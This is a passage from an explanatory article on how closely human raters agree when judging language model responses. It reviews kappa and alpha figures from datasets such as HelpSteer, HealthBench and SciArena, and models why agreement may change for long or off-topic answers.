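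Coherence had the lowest agreement at the first two stages and almost the lowest at the end, but this doesn't mean that raters were further apart on it. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and a narrow range of quality lowers kappa. Working back from the final kappas and the spread of the published scores, two raters typically differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points on coherence and by 0.8 to 0.9 points on helpfulness. (The ranges allow for the spread describing either single or averaged scores.)

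### The 0.890 in HelpSteer3-Preference

The weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, an apparent large improvement on HelpSteer2, covers only the 40,476 comparisons that Wang and colleagues released after removing many disagreements. They first discarded every comparison in which any rater said that neither response was valid. They then kept the three closest ratings of each remaining comparison and discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3.

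These rules guarantee a fairly high kappa. If three ratings span at most two points, the average squared difference between them cannot exceed 2.67. Given the spread of preferences in the released data, ratings paired at random would have an average squared difference of about 7.6. Kappa therefore could not have been much lower than 1 − 2.67/7.6, or 0.65. The actual figure is well above this minimum, so the raters who were kept did agree closely, but it is weak evidence of how often a new rater would agree with them.

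The dataset has four parts, and their figures also need care:

| Part | Average response length (characters) | Spread of preferences (standard deviation) | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,734 | 2.04 | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 1,700 | 2.06 | 0.894 |
| Code | 2,101 | 1.92 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 1,157 | 1.70 | 0.857 |

The multilingual part has the shortest responses and the lowest kappa, but length is probably not the reason. Its raters worked for a different contractor and more often chose "slightly better", so their preferences were less spread out, which tends to lower kappa. The same back-calculation as for coherence gives a typical gap between two raters of 0.9 to 1 point in both the general and the multilingual parts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the general raters' contractor may have trained them, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. If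 so, the training raised kappa without bringing the raters' judgments closer together.

These figures also show no clear effect of expertise on agreement. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science part and software engineering work experience for the code part, but agreement was about the same as in the general part, which had lower entry requirements. Filtering would hide much of any difference.

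### Single scores and preferences

Developers often collect preferences because they expect people to find comparing two responses easier than scoring one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 prompts with two responses each from a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. Thirty-three raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, used both formats. They scored individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response in each pair and said whether it was a little or much better. Two people rated each item.

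| Measure | Single scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, all items | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa without items rated three or more points apart | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Both raters favor the same response, or both favor neither | 54% | 59% |
| Raters favor opposite responses | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa for which response is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For single scores, the last three rows come from comparing the scores that a rater gave to the two responses. Asking raters directly for a preference produced more matching choices but also more contradictory ones, and kappa barely changed, so the study gives no reason to think that preferences are more reliable than single scores. The instructions to judge "quality" were deliberately vague, and a project with detailed guidelines might find a difference.

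In the second row, removing about a tenth of the items raised kappa for single scores from 0.48 to 0.70, although the raters received no new instructions. HelpSteer2's kappa rose only slightly more, from 0.465 to 0.706. Its clearer guidelines may have helped, but filtering alone can produce a rise of about that size.

Raters also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. The overlap between the most disputed items in each format was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the items were identical. A project that discards disputed items would discard mostly different material depending on the format it used. This is a problem for the idea that some responses are simply ambiguous, and findings about which responses divide raters may not carry over from scores to preferences.

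### Experts judging medical and professional work

Raters can agree closely even on a long piece of work, though expertise does not guarantee high agreement. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three specialists checked whether the work met each of a list of criteria. Pairs of specialists gave the same verdict 99.8 percent of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.996. The criteria left almost no room for opinion because they covered things such as calculated values, required fields and formatting rules.

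Experts agreed much less when they had to judge the work as a whole. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, such as preparing reports, spreadsheets and slides. Each comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed 70.8 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. MKA measures agreement the same way for its pass-or-fail verdicts, so the gap between the two results mostly reflects what the experts had to decide.

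Graders in GDPval agreed most often when judging weaker models. The paper attributes this to the models' work being easier to tell apart from a human's, but chance probably contributes too. If two graders each prefer the human's work 85 percent of the time and choose independently, they will agree on 74.5 percent of comparisons. If each prefers it 50 percent of the time, they will agree on half. Patwardhan and colleagues do not correct for chance agreement because they consider kappa and alpha less suitable for scores with a middle value, although weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha can handle such scores.

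Agreement on medical answers falls between these extremes. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers to German exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in view. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. The same physicians also rated how difficult the questions were, and their agreement on difficulty had an alpha of only 0.21.

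HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating health advice from language models, contains longer answers, and physicians judge whether each one meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Overall, 77 percent of judgments were passes, and two physicians who each passed 77 percent of answers at random would disagree about 35 percent of the time. The published figures imply a kappa of only about 0.38.

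Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 percent as disagreement over particular cases and inconsistency within each physician. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no separate term for the response and the remainder therefore includes real differences in answer quality. They also found that unclear prompts were an avoidable cause of disagreement. The odds of a split more than doubled when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but did not change when the medical question itself was uncertain.

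Agreement on whole answers can be higher than this without any reported filtering. SciArena is a website where researchers compare long answers based on scientific papers. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 400 of these comparisons and had a second expert from a similar field repeat each one. The two experts made the same choice 82 percent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Kappa ranged from 0.70 in the humanities and social sciences to 0.82 in healthcare. Agreement might have been lower if the second expert had come from a different field.

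### One set of ratings, several figures

These results can't be ranked by agreement, partly because the studies use different statistics. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated 449 days' worth of model responses. For interpretation, one of the qualities they rated, alpha was 0.49, the single-rater ICC was 0.51 and the ICC for the average of all four raters was 0.81. A paper that reported only the last figure would seem to have much more reliable raters.

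Medical studies sometimes report reliability for ratings averaged across several experts. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) describes its expert ratings as highly reliable, with ICCs from 0.75 to 0.94. Those ICCs are for the average of five experts and correspond to about 0.37 to 0.76 for one expert. The averaged ratings may be adequate for comparing models, which is what the study used them for, but their ICCs don't show that any two experts would agree.

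Other agreement statistics can differ just as much on the same ratings. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists rated how appropriate a teaching system's keywords were. They gave the same score 41 percent of the time and were within a point of each other 80 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.71, the average kappa between two radiologists was 0.63 and alpha was 0.34. *SciRAG* (2025) reports only a correlation, of around 0.87, for three experts who rated long scientific answers. That correlation can't be compared with an alpha or a kappa from another study.

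A study's choice of responses can also produce unusually high agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 responses from GPT-2, a small and outdated model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.97. A mixture of obviously good and obviously useless answers could explain this, but the figure is so far above others for open-ended answers that the result needs replicating before anyone treats it as normal.

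The best way to measure how much agreement drops for long or off-topic responses is within a single study that uses the same raters, scale, statistic and filtering rules throughout. If we compared a kappa for short answers in one paper with an alpha for long answers in another, the gap would mostly reflect other differences between the papers.

### How far raters agree with themselves

Raters who don't judge the same responses consistently can't be expected to agree reliably with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that existing benchmarks contain no data on this consistency in human raters. Their experiments tested automatic judges, which were often inconsistent. On MT-Bench, the most consistent of three models gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 percent of the time.

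SciArena is an exception. Zhao and colleagues asked experts to repeat their comparisons after at least two weeks, and the experts made the same choice 94 percent of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. Between different experts, it was 0.76. Weighted kappa behaves roughly like a share of variance, which suggests that momentary error accounts for about 9 percent of the variation and lasting differences between experts for about 15 percent. Most of the disagreement thus seems to come from experts who consistently hold different views. Some experts may have remembered their earlier choices, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

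People were much less consistent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, only one of which used personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance.

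A simple calculation shows what 68 percent would mean for agreement between people. Suppose each person has a settled preference and reports it with probability *p*, choosing the other answer by mistake the rest of the time. They will make the same choice twice with probability:

*p² + (1 − p)²*

This equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. Two people with identical tastes and the same error rate would therefore agree 68 percent of the time, and people with different tastes would usually agree less. With raters this inconsistent, a project could expect at most about 70 percent agreement. The calculation ignores ties, which the study counted as a change of mind.

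Raters' judgments can also change with the question they are asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that raters' scores agreed with their own preferences only 60 percent of the time. Two different people who both gave preferences agreed about as often (59 percent), although kappa was higher within a person (0.50) than between people (0.40).

Ratings of responses to similar prompts provide weaker evidence of inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. Some of those differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

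Raters who are consistent with themselves can still disagree widely with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were and later saw some of the same pairs again in reverse order. They were highly consistent with themselves, but alpha between different people was only 0.37 for overall similarity. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a similar difference in standards among its five raters. One marked 1 of 30 outputs as below target for staying within scope, while another marked 13. The study also tested raters' self-consistency, but on only five repeated questions, too few for a precise estimate.

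Having raters score the same response twice could help explain a drop in agreement on long responses. If raters also become less consistent with themselves as responses get longer, fatigue or missed details are likely causes. If they stay consistent but still disagree with each other, they probably have different views about what a long response should contain, and reading more carefully would not make them agree.

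## Why agreement can fall as responses get longer

Two studies found that people agreed less on longer texts, another found almost no agreement on texts of about 4,000 words, and a fourth found no connection between length and disagreement. None gave the same raters short and long versions of otherwise similar responses, so they can't show that length itself lowers agreement. There are still good reasons to expect that it often does, and one to expect the opposite.

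### Measurements so far

The broadest comparison covers political texts rather than model responses. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. All three independently answered a yes-or-no question about every text, such as whether a passage from a parliamentary speech used emotive language. They checked whether six features predicted how much their answers differed: length, rare words, hedging, negation, pronouns with unclear referents, and defects such as spelling mistakes. Length was the only statistically significant predictor, and they disagreed more on longer texts. They compared texts within the same study, so the result can't be due to longer texts coming from studies with harder questions.

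The effect of length for people could still be due to chance. The team estimated 12 effects, six for people and six for language models. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one result would pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The estimated effect of length for language models was in the same direction but not significant.

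Length also had no clear effect on how often 165 crowd workers matched the three coders. Their agreement with the coders fell by about one percentage point for every extra 100 words, or 0.3 points when comparing texts from the same study, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Clearer instructions made a far larger difference. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote them for one task, alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

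Stories are closer to what people ask chatbots to write. In *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), crowd workers and a separate group of university volunteers scored stories from 1 to 5. Language models wrote most of the stories, and people wrote the rest. Three raters scored each story, and the table shows how closely one rater's scores correlated with the average of the other two.

| Quality | Crowd, 5 sentences | Crowd, 10 sentences | Crowd, about 20 sentences | Volunteers, 5 sentences | Volunteers, 10 sentences | Volunteers, about 20 sentences |
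|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Coherence | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Relevance to the title or prompt | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Logic | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Interest | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The crowd workers agreed most on the shortest stories and least on the longest for all five qualities. The volunteers' agreement followed this pattern less consistently. It was lowest on the longest stories for coherence, relevance and logic, but highest on the ten-sentence stories for coherence, relevance and interest.

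Genre changed along with length. The five-sentence stories described everyday events, the ten-sentence ones were fiction based on prompts from a Reddit forum, and the longest were news reports. The news reports also varied less in quality. Crowd workers' average coherence scores for the best and worst sources (the models and the human authors) differed by 1.2 points for news, 1.5 for the everyday stories and 2.0 for the fiction. That narrower range would by itself lower the correlations.

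A narrower range of quality probably doesn't fully explain the drop in agreement, because it would normally make exact matches more common, and they became rarer. All three crowd workers gave the same coherence score to 25 percent of the five-sentence stories but only 13 percent of the news reports. The crowd workers therefore seem to have disagreed more about the news reports, though the reason could be length, genre or both.

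In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) trained models to write much longer texts from detailed instructions. Two freelancers read samples averaging about 4,000 words and judged whether each text met each of about ten requirements fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.0 for one model's texts and 0.2 for the other's. When they chose which of two texts handled a requirement better, alpha was 0.0 for coherence and informativeness, and 0.1 for enjoyment.

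Pham and colleagues blame the length of the texts, which sometimes made the narrative hard to follow. But they had no short texts for comparison, and the requirements may also have lowered agreement. Some concerned tone and style, which leave plenty of room for opinion. Most disagreements were over whether a text met a requirement fully or only partly. By contrast, the specialists in MKA agreed almost perfectly on long pieces of work, using criteria that left almost nothing to opinion.

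In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) found that the length of a text, measured in characters, words or sentences, was almost completely unrelated to how much raters disagreed about it. Three people rated 1,000 Estonian news articles, opinion pieces and other web texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). They disagreed considerably, with correlations between pairs of raters ranging from 0.53 to 0.63. The raters also tended to judge longer texts as more subjective.

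Gailit and colleagues limited the Estonian texts to 6,000 characters, perhaps 800 words, partly because they feared that a rater might forget the beginning of a longer text and score only the ending. Their result is good evidence that length made little difference to agreement within that limit, but agreement could still fall on texts of several thousand words.

The difference between the Estonian and the political results may also come from the tasks. A text is often subjective throughout, so raters can form similar impressions from different parts of it. But a single sentence may determine whether a speech concerns fiscal policy, and a longer speech has more sentences that could be borderline. Nakamura and colleagues similarly suspect that disagreement depends less on general features of the language than on how particular passages fit the coding rules, such as whether a polite word of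 thanks in parliament counts as emotive.

### What a controlled test would need

A controlled test would collect a short and a long response to each prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, created responses this way to study factual errors. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for answers of about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words and changed nothing else in the request. The topic stayed the same, but the longer answers contained more errors. If raters agreed less on those answers, the errors might be the reason, rather than the length.

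The researcher would therefore need to edit the responses so that the short and long versions were equally accurate and relevant. It would also help to lengthen them in different ways, such as adding useful detail in one version and repeating the same points in another, because raters who agree that repetition is bad may disagree about how much detail is good.

The same people should rate responses of every length, but nobody should see two versions of the same response, because the first could affect their opinion of the second. The order should be random so that long responses don't all come at the end of a tiring session. The results should give the response variance and the rater variance separately.

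The test would also have to be large. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.60 on short responses and 0.50 on long ones. A study with separate sets of short and long responses would need about 760 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Crowd workers in the story study rated 140 of the shortest stories and 80 of the longest, which is enough to detect a large drop but not a moderate one.

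### Partial reading and fatigue

The simplest explanation for a drop in agreement is that some raters don't read everything. Paying by the task can encourage this. Xie and colleagues paid crowd workers $2.50 for a set of seven five-sentence stories and $4.50 for a set of seven news reports, based on how long they expected the work to take. Workers received 80 percent more for the news reports but had roughly eight times as much text to read, so those who read all of it earned far less per word.

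The freelancers in the Suri study also had little time. They spent 20 to 25 minutes on each text of about 4,000 words. Reading that much takes about 17 minutes at a typical 240 words per minute, which leaves three to eight minutes to find and highlight the relevant passages and judge about ten requirements. They may have checked requirements as they read, but careful rereading would have been difficult.

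Partial reading lowers agreement only if raters read different parts. If everyone stops after the opening, their scores may match closely, and a serious mistake on the second page will not affect any score. High agreement on long responses therefore does not guarantee that raters read them to the end.

There is little direct evidence of how much partial reading or fatigue affects agreement. Two people who tested the Estonian task beforehand said longer texts needed more focus and thought, but longer texts did not produce more disagreement in the main study. Nakamura and colleagues found that, among crowd workers given the same task, those who spent longer on the survey were no more likely to match the three coders. However, they had only each worker's total time, so they could not tell whether workers hurried through the longest texts.

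A more direct test would be to put the same mistake in different places. One group of raters could see a response with a false statement in its second paragraph, and another group could see the same response with that statement in the second-to-last paragraph. If the late mistake lowers scores less on average and divides raters more, a likely explanation is that some raters didn't read to the end. If it lowers everyone's score equally, raters are probably reading the whole response.

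### Errors that one rater catches and another misses

Longer answers usually contain more errors for raters to find. In the GPT-4o experiment, 94.5 percent of the statements in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5 percent in 500-word biographies. For other topics, such as the Hendra virus, accuracy fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. An automatic fact-checker produced these figures by comparing each statement with Wikipedia and, if necessary, search results. In a separate check of 786 statements, it agreed with the majority of three people 89 percent of the time.

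The number of errors rises much faster than the error rate because a longer answer also contains more statements. If the number of statements grows in proportion to length, a 500-word answer has about eight times as many errors as a 100-word answer, for both biographies and the other topics.

Zhao and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop in accuracy. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they put a false detail into the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue. The accuracy of the remaining sentences hardly changed. They also found that passages were no less accurate when more text came before them. The explanation that best fit the results was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, since accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several.

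This affects raters because the errors are likely to be where they are hardest to catch. In the ordinary biographies, 97 percent of statements in the first sentence were correct, compared with 91 percent in later sentences. Someone who reads only the opening will miss most of the errors. Even a careful reader may not recognize a mistake about an obscure film role or a minor award without looking it up. Newer models may make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but as long as they use their most reliable knowledge first, the remaining errors will tend to come late.

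A simple calculation shows how missed errors affect agreement. Suppose a response contains one serious error, and each rater independently notices it with probability *d*. The chance that one of two raters notices it and the other doesn't is:

*2 × d × (1 − d)*

If an error is near the start of a short answer and each rater independently has a 90 percent chance of noticing it, two raters will differ 18 percent of the time. If the error is deep inside a long answer and the chance is only 50 percent, they will differ half the time. If the chance falls to 10 percent, they will again differ only 18 percent of the time, but their scores will be less accurate because nearly everyone misses the error.

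As the number of errors in a response grows, raters agree more often on whether it contains any error, but less on how many points to subtract. Suppose that each rater independently notices 70 percent of errors. Asked whether a response contains any error, two raters will give different answers 42 percent of the time when there is one error, but only about 5 percent of the time when there are three, since both will almost certainly find at least one. If they instead subtract points for every error they find, the difference between the numbers of errors they find matters, and its standard deviation rises from 0.65 when there is one error to 1.8 when there are eight.

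### Different weights on good and bad parts

Raters can notice exactly the same faults and still give different scores. Suppose a response has ten parts of equal length. On a scale from 1 to 5, everyone who reads them would give each of the first six parts a 5 and each of the last four a 1. The score for the whole response depends on how a rater combines them:

| How the rater reaches a score | Score |
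|---|---|
| Averages all ten parts | 3.4 |
| Stops reading halfway | 5 |
| Lets the worst part decide | 1 |

Raters can give a long response scores that cover the whole scale even when they don't disagree about any individual part. For example, a response might have ten parts, six that deserve a 5 and four that deserve a 1 on a five-point scale. One rater averages the parts and gives the response 3.4. The second reads only five parts, all of them good, and gives it a 5. The third reads everything but gives it a 1, believing that a response is only as good as its weakest part, which is a reasonable view if the subject is medication or electrical wiring.

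A short response can cause the same problem. If one part is worth 5 and another is worth 1, the three methods give 3, 5 and 1. Raters disagree because the response is uneven, and a longer response has more chances to be uneven. Suppose each part independently has a 10 percent chance of being bad, and good parts are worth 5 and bad parts 1. The last two columns show the average scores that two raters would give over many such responses.

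| Number of parts | Chance of at least one bad part | Rater who averages | Rater who goes by the worst part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 27% | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 65% | 4.6 | 2.4 |

On one-part responses, the two raters always give the same score. On ten-part responses, they are 2.2 points apart on average, although the writing is no worse. The rater who goes by the worst part looks much more severe, but adjusting that rater's scores by a fixed amount would not close the gap, because the two raters agree on a ten-part response with no bad parts. When one part is bad, that rater gives the response 1 and the other gives it 4.6. In the simple model of a score described earlier, much of this difference is a reaction to particular responses rather than habitual severity.

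The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because few people would give a 1 to an otherwise excellent answer with one bad paragraph. Quality also tends to be similar throughout a response, so bad parts are likely to occur together. The gap would still grow with length if some raters give bad parts extra weight and others don't. Rating each part separately can show whether raters disagree about the parts or only about how to combine them.

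### When more text makes scores steadier

If all raters read the whole response and weighed its parts in the same way, they could agree more on longer responses. A student's score is steadier on a 50-question exam than on a five-question one because lucky guesses and careless slips tend to cancel out. Similarly, a rater who misjudges one paragraph of a long answer may make the opposite mistake in another.

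Suppose the quality of a part has a variance of 1, half from differences between whole responses and half from differences between parts of the same response. Each rater misjudges every part by a random amount with a variance of 1. For a one-part response, reliability is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. For a ten-part response, averaging shrinks the variance between parts from 0.50 to 0.05 and the error variance from 1 to 0.10, so reliability rises to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.10), or 0.85.

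This improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. If a rater also likes or dislikes the response as a whole, perhaps because of its tone, that reaction affects every part and does not cancel out. The table shows the effect of such reactions when their variance is 0.50 and when they become stronger as the response gets longer.

| | One part | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction to the whole response | 0.50 | 0.85 |
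| Reaction with the same variance at both lengths | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Reaction whose variance doubles for ten parts | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Length therefore raises reliability in the first two cases and lowers it in the third. This could help explain why the published results are mixed. Agreement may rise with length in a study whose raters differ mainly through small, independent slips, and fall in one whose raters differ in their tastes. Very short texts can also be hard to judge because they contain too little information, so Gailit and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 100 characters.

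### Different tastes in detail

Some people want a full explanation, while others want a quick answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this difference was the most common cause of disagreement between raters in two datasets based mainly on requests from real users.

The first dataset, MultiPref, contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair and either declared a tie or said which response was better and whether their preference was slight or significant. The second is a version of HelpSteer2 with about 12,000 pairs, including those NVIDIA had left out of its main release because raters disagreed so much. Three to five raters had given each response its own score, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other and counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

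Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is far below the 0.791 for helpfulness in NVIDIA's main release, partly because it includes the disputed pairs and partly because subtracting two scores combines the errors in both.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out those on which every rater had called a tie or had only a slight preference. These disagreements made up 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

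To find out why raters had disagreed, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen cases from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then independently coded 50 new cases from each dataset, and could assign more than one cause to a case. They agreed reasonably well on the causes, but not perfectly. When only identical sets of causes counted as a match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

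| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of a lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
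| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

In one example of a split over detail, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response went through factors such as style and personal preference in 356 words. The second explained in 53 words that the choice depends on the person's taste. Neither is wrong, and a user might want either one.

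These percentages come from the 2024 version of the paper. In the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also attribute most disagreements to factors such as unclear tasks and response style. The percentages are uncertain because the samples were small. With 50 cases, a result of 38 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 52 percent, so the difference between 38 and 44 percent could easily be due to chance.

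The figures also cover only the pairs on which raters split. If 38 percent of those pairs involved a difference in detail, and splits made up 39 percent of MultiPref, verbosity contributed to a split in about 15 percent of all its pairs. The same calculation gives about 11 percent for HelpSteer2. These percentages don't show whether pairs with a large difference in length divide raters more often than other pairs, because the coders didn't look for differences in detail among the pairs on which raters agreed. If 38 percent of those pairs also had one, a difference in detail would not help to predict a split.

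Coders can also mistake random error for taste. If two careful raters with identical tastes disagreed only because one accidentally chose the wrong response, a coder who saw that one response was much longer might reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples make that plausible, but the evidence would be firmer if they showed that the same people repeatedly favor short responses.

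The verbosity figures concern differences between two responses, not how long both are. Two 600-word responses could offer the same amount of detail and cause no split over length, while a 53-word and a 356-word response could divide raters even though both are fairly short. The results are good evidence that people want different amounts of detail, but they do not show that agreement falls as all the responses in a dataset get longer.

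### When raters share a liking for length

Raters who all like long responses will agree more often, even if they pay little attention to the content. Suppose each rater picks the longer of two responses 90 percent of the time, whatever the responses contain. Two raters will then agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the longer response appears first in half of the pairs, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.64. That would look like fairly good agreement on quality, even though the raters judged only length.

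Suppose that 60 percent of raters always pick the longer response and 40 percent always pick the shorter one. Two randomly chosen raters will agree only 52 percent of the time, and kappa will be about 0.04, but the longer response will win most of the votes. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with earlier research that found a general preference for longer responses, because raters as a group can favor length even when many individuals prefer shorter responses.

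Pooled votes would show a preference for longer responses in both examples. To tell whether raters share that preference or disagree about length, a researcher needs to know how often each rater picks the longer response over many pairs. In the first example, every rater would pick it about 90 percent of the time. In the second, some raters would always pick it and others never would. Researchers could take the second group's low kappa as a useful warning, but they could miss the first group's bias because its kappa is higher, and developers could then pass that bias on to a reward model.

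## Why raters split on answers that drift from the question

Raters can disagree even about short responses. In one 2026 study, two people judged whether 240 short answers responded to the request, and they agreed on barely half. Raters probably agree more easily about an answer that has nothing to do with the question than about one that is partly relevant, although the evidence for this is indirect.

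### Irrelevant, drifting and neighboring answers

"Off-topic" covers several faults, and raters have to decide something different for each one. The table shows four possible responses to the user who asked whether a sourdough starter with grey liquid on top is still usable.

| Fault | Response | What raters have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant throughout | A history of bakers in the California gold rush | Very little |
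| Drift | The right advice, then wild yeast, the gold rush, flour and rye bread | How much the later text should count |
| Unrequested material | The right advice, then a weekly feeding schedule | Whether the user would want the schedule |
| Neighboring question | How to stop grey liquid from forming | Whether this is an answer at all |

Suppose a user asks whether they can keep their sourdough starter, and the response discusses only starters but answers a related question instead. A rater who checks only for off-topic paragraphs will find nothing wrong with it.

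*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) labels near misses of this kind separately from invented idioms. The benchmark gives language models a meaning in Persian and asks for an idiom or proverb that expresses it. For someone who regrets a wrong action and firmly decides not to repeat it, the model answered "to break a vow", a real idiom that implies repeating the mistake. For a person who feels superior to others, the answer was "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. The benchmark labels the first answer incorrect and the second hallucinated. A native speaker can often tell at once that an idiom does not exist, but deciding whether a real idiom is close enough in meaning takes more judgment. Near misses may therefore divide raters more than invented idioms do.

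### Decisions that instructions often leave open

To score a partly relevant response, a rater has to decide what the user asked for, where the response goes off topic, whether the extra material is useful, and how much credit to give a good opening. If two raters have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each decision, and the decisions are independent, they will agree on all four only about 41 percent of the time. They might still give the same score for different reasons.

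A user's request is often less clear than it looks. On a narrow reading, the sourdough question needs only a yes or no, but a more generous reader would also expect advice on what to do next. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, found that raters can see irrelevance even in text by a competent writer. They showed crowd workers the first sentence of a news article and asked them to mark errors in a paragraph that continued it. When the paragraph came from the real article, the workers marked "off-prompt" text more often than any other kind of error, and the researchers suspect that many of these marks were false alarms. A reporter might open with one family's rent and move on to housing policy, and someone who sees only the first sentence and the next paragraph could miss the connection.

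Another example from Dou and colleagues began with a question about whether the reader would rather be outdoors than stuck inside with ringing phones. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, continued with more questions, such as whether the reader could leave work at work. They say this continuation is not literally off-prompt but seems out of place beside others that read like an article.

Raters can also disagree about where the drift begins. In the training material for the crowd workers, a paragraph about the joys of owning a dog contains one sentence about how rarely people visit the dentist, then returns to dogs. Most people would mark that same sentence. The sourdough response drifts more gradually. Its passage on wild yeast could help explain where the liquid comes from, so one rater might consider it relevant and say the drift starts with the gold rush, while another might say it starts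 with the yeast.

Some projects decide in advance whether extra material should count against a response. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, asked raters to compare a model's next reply in a conversation with one written by a professional scriptwriter. If the model's reply contained everything in the scriptwriter's but was wordier or more detailed, raters could give it at most 3 out of 5 for matching content. The instructions also let them call a reply unreasonable for giving too much information. Rules like these can raise agreement by imposing one preference on all raters, but another project could just as sensibly reward the extra detail.

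Rosa gave the sourdough response a 5 and Beth gave it a 2 because they differed on how much credit its good opening deserved. A yes-or-no question can make such a difference look larger or smaller than it is. Subasic and colleagues asked whether each reply was a reasonable way to continue the conversation, with no middle option. Two raters who both find a response borderline could give opposite answers to that question, and two raters would both say yes even if one thought the response excellent and the other only acceptable.

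### Two raters and 240 short answers

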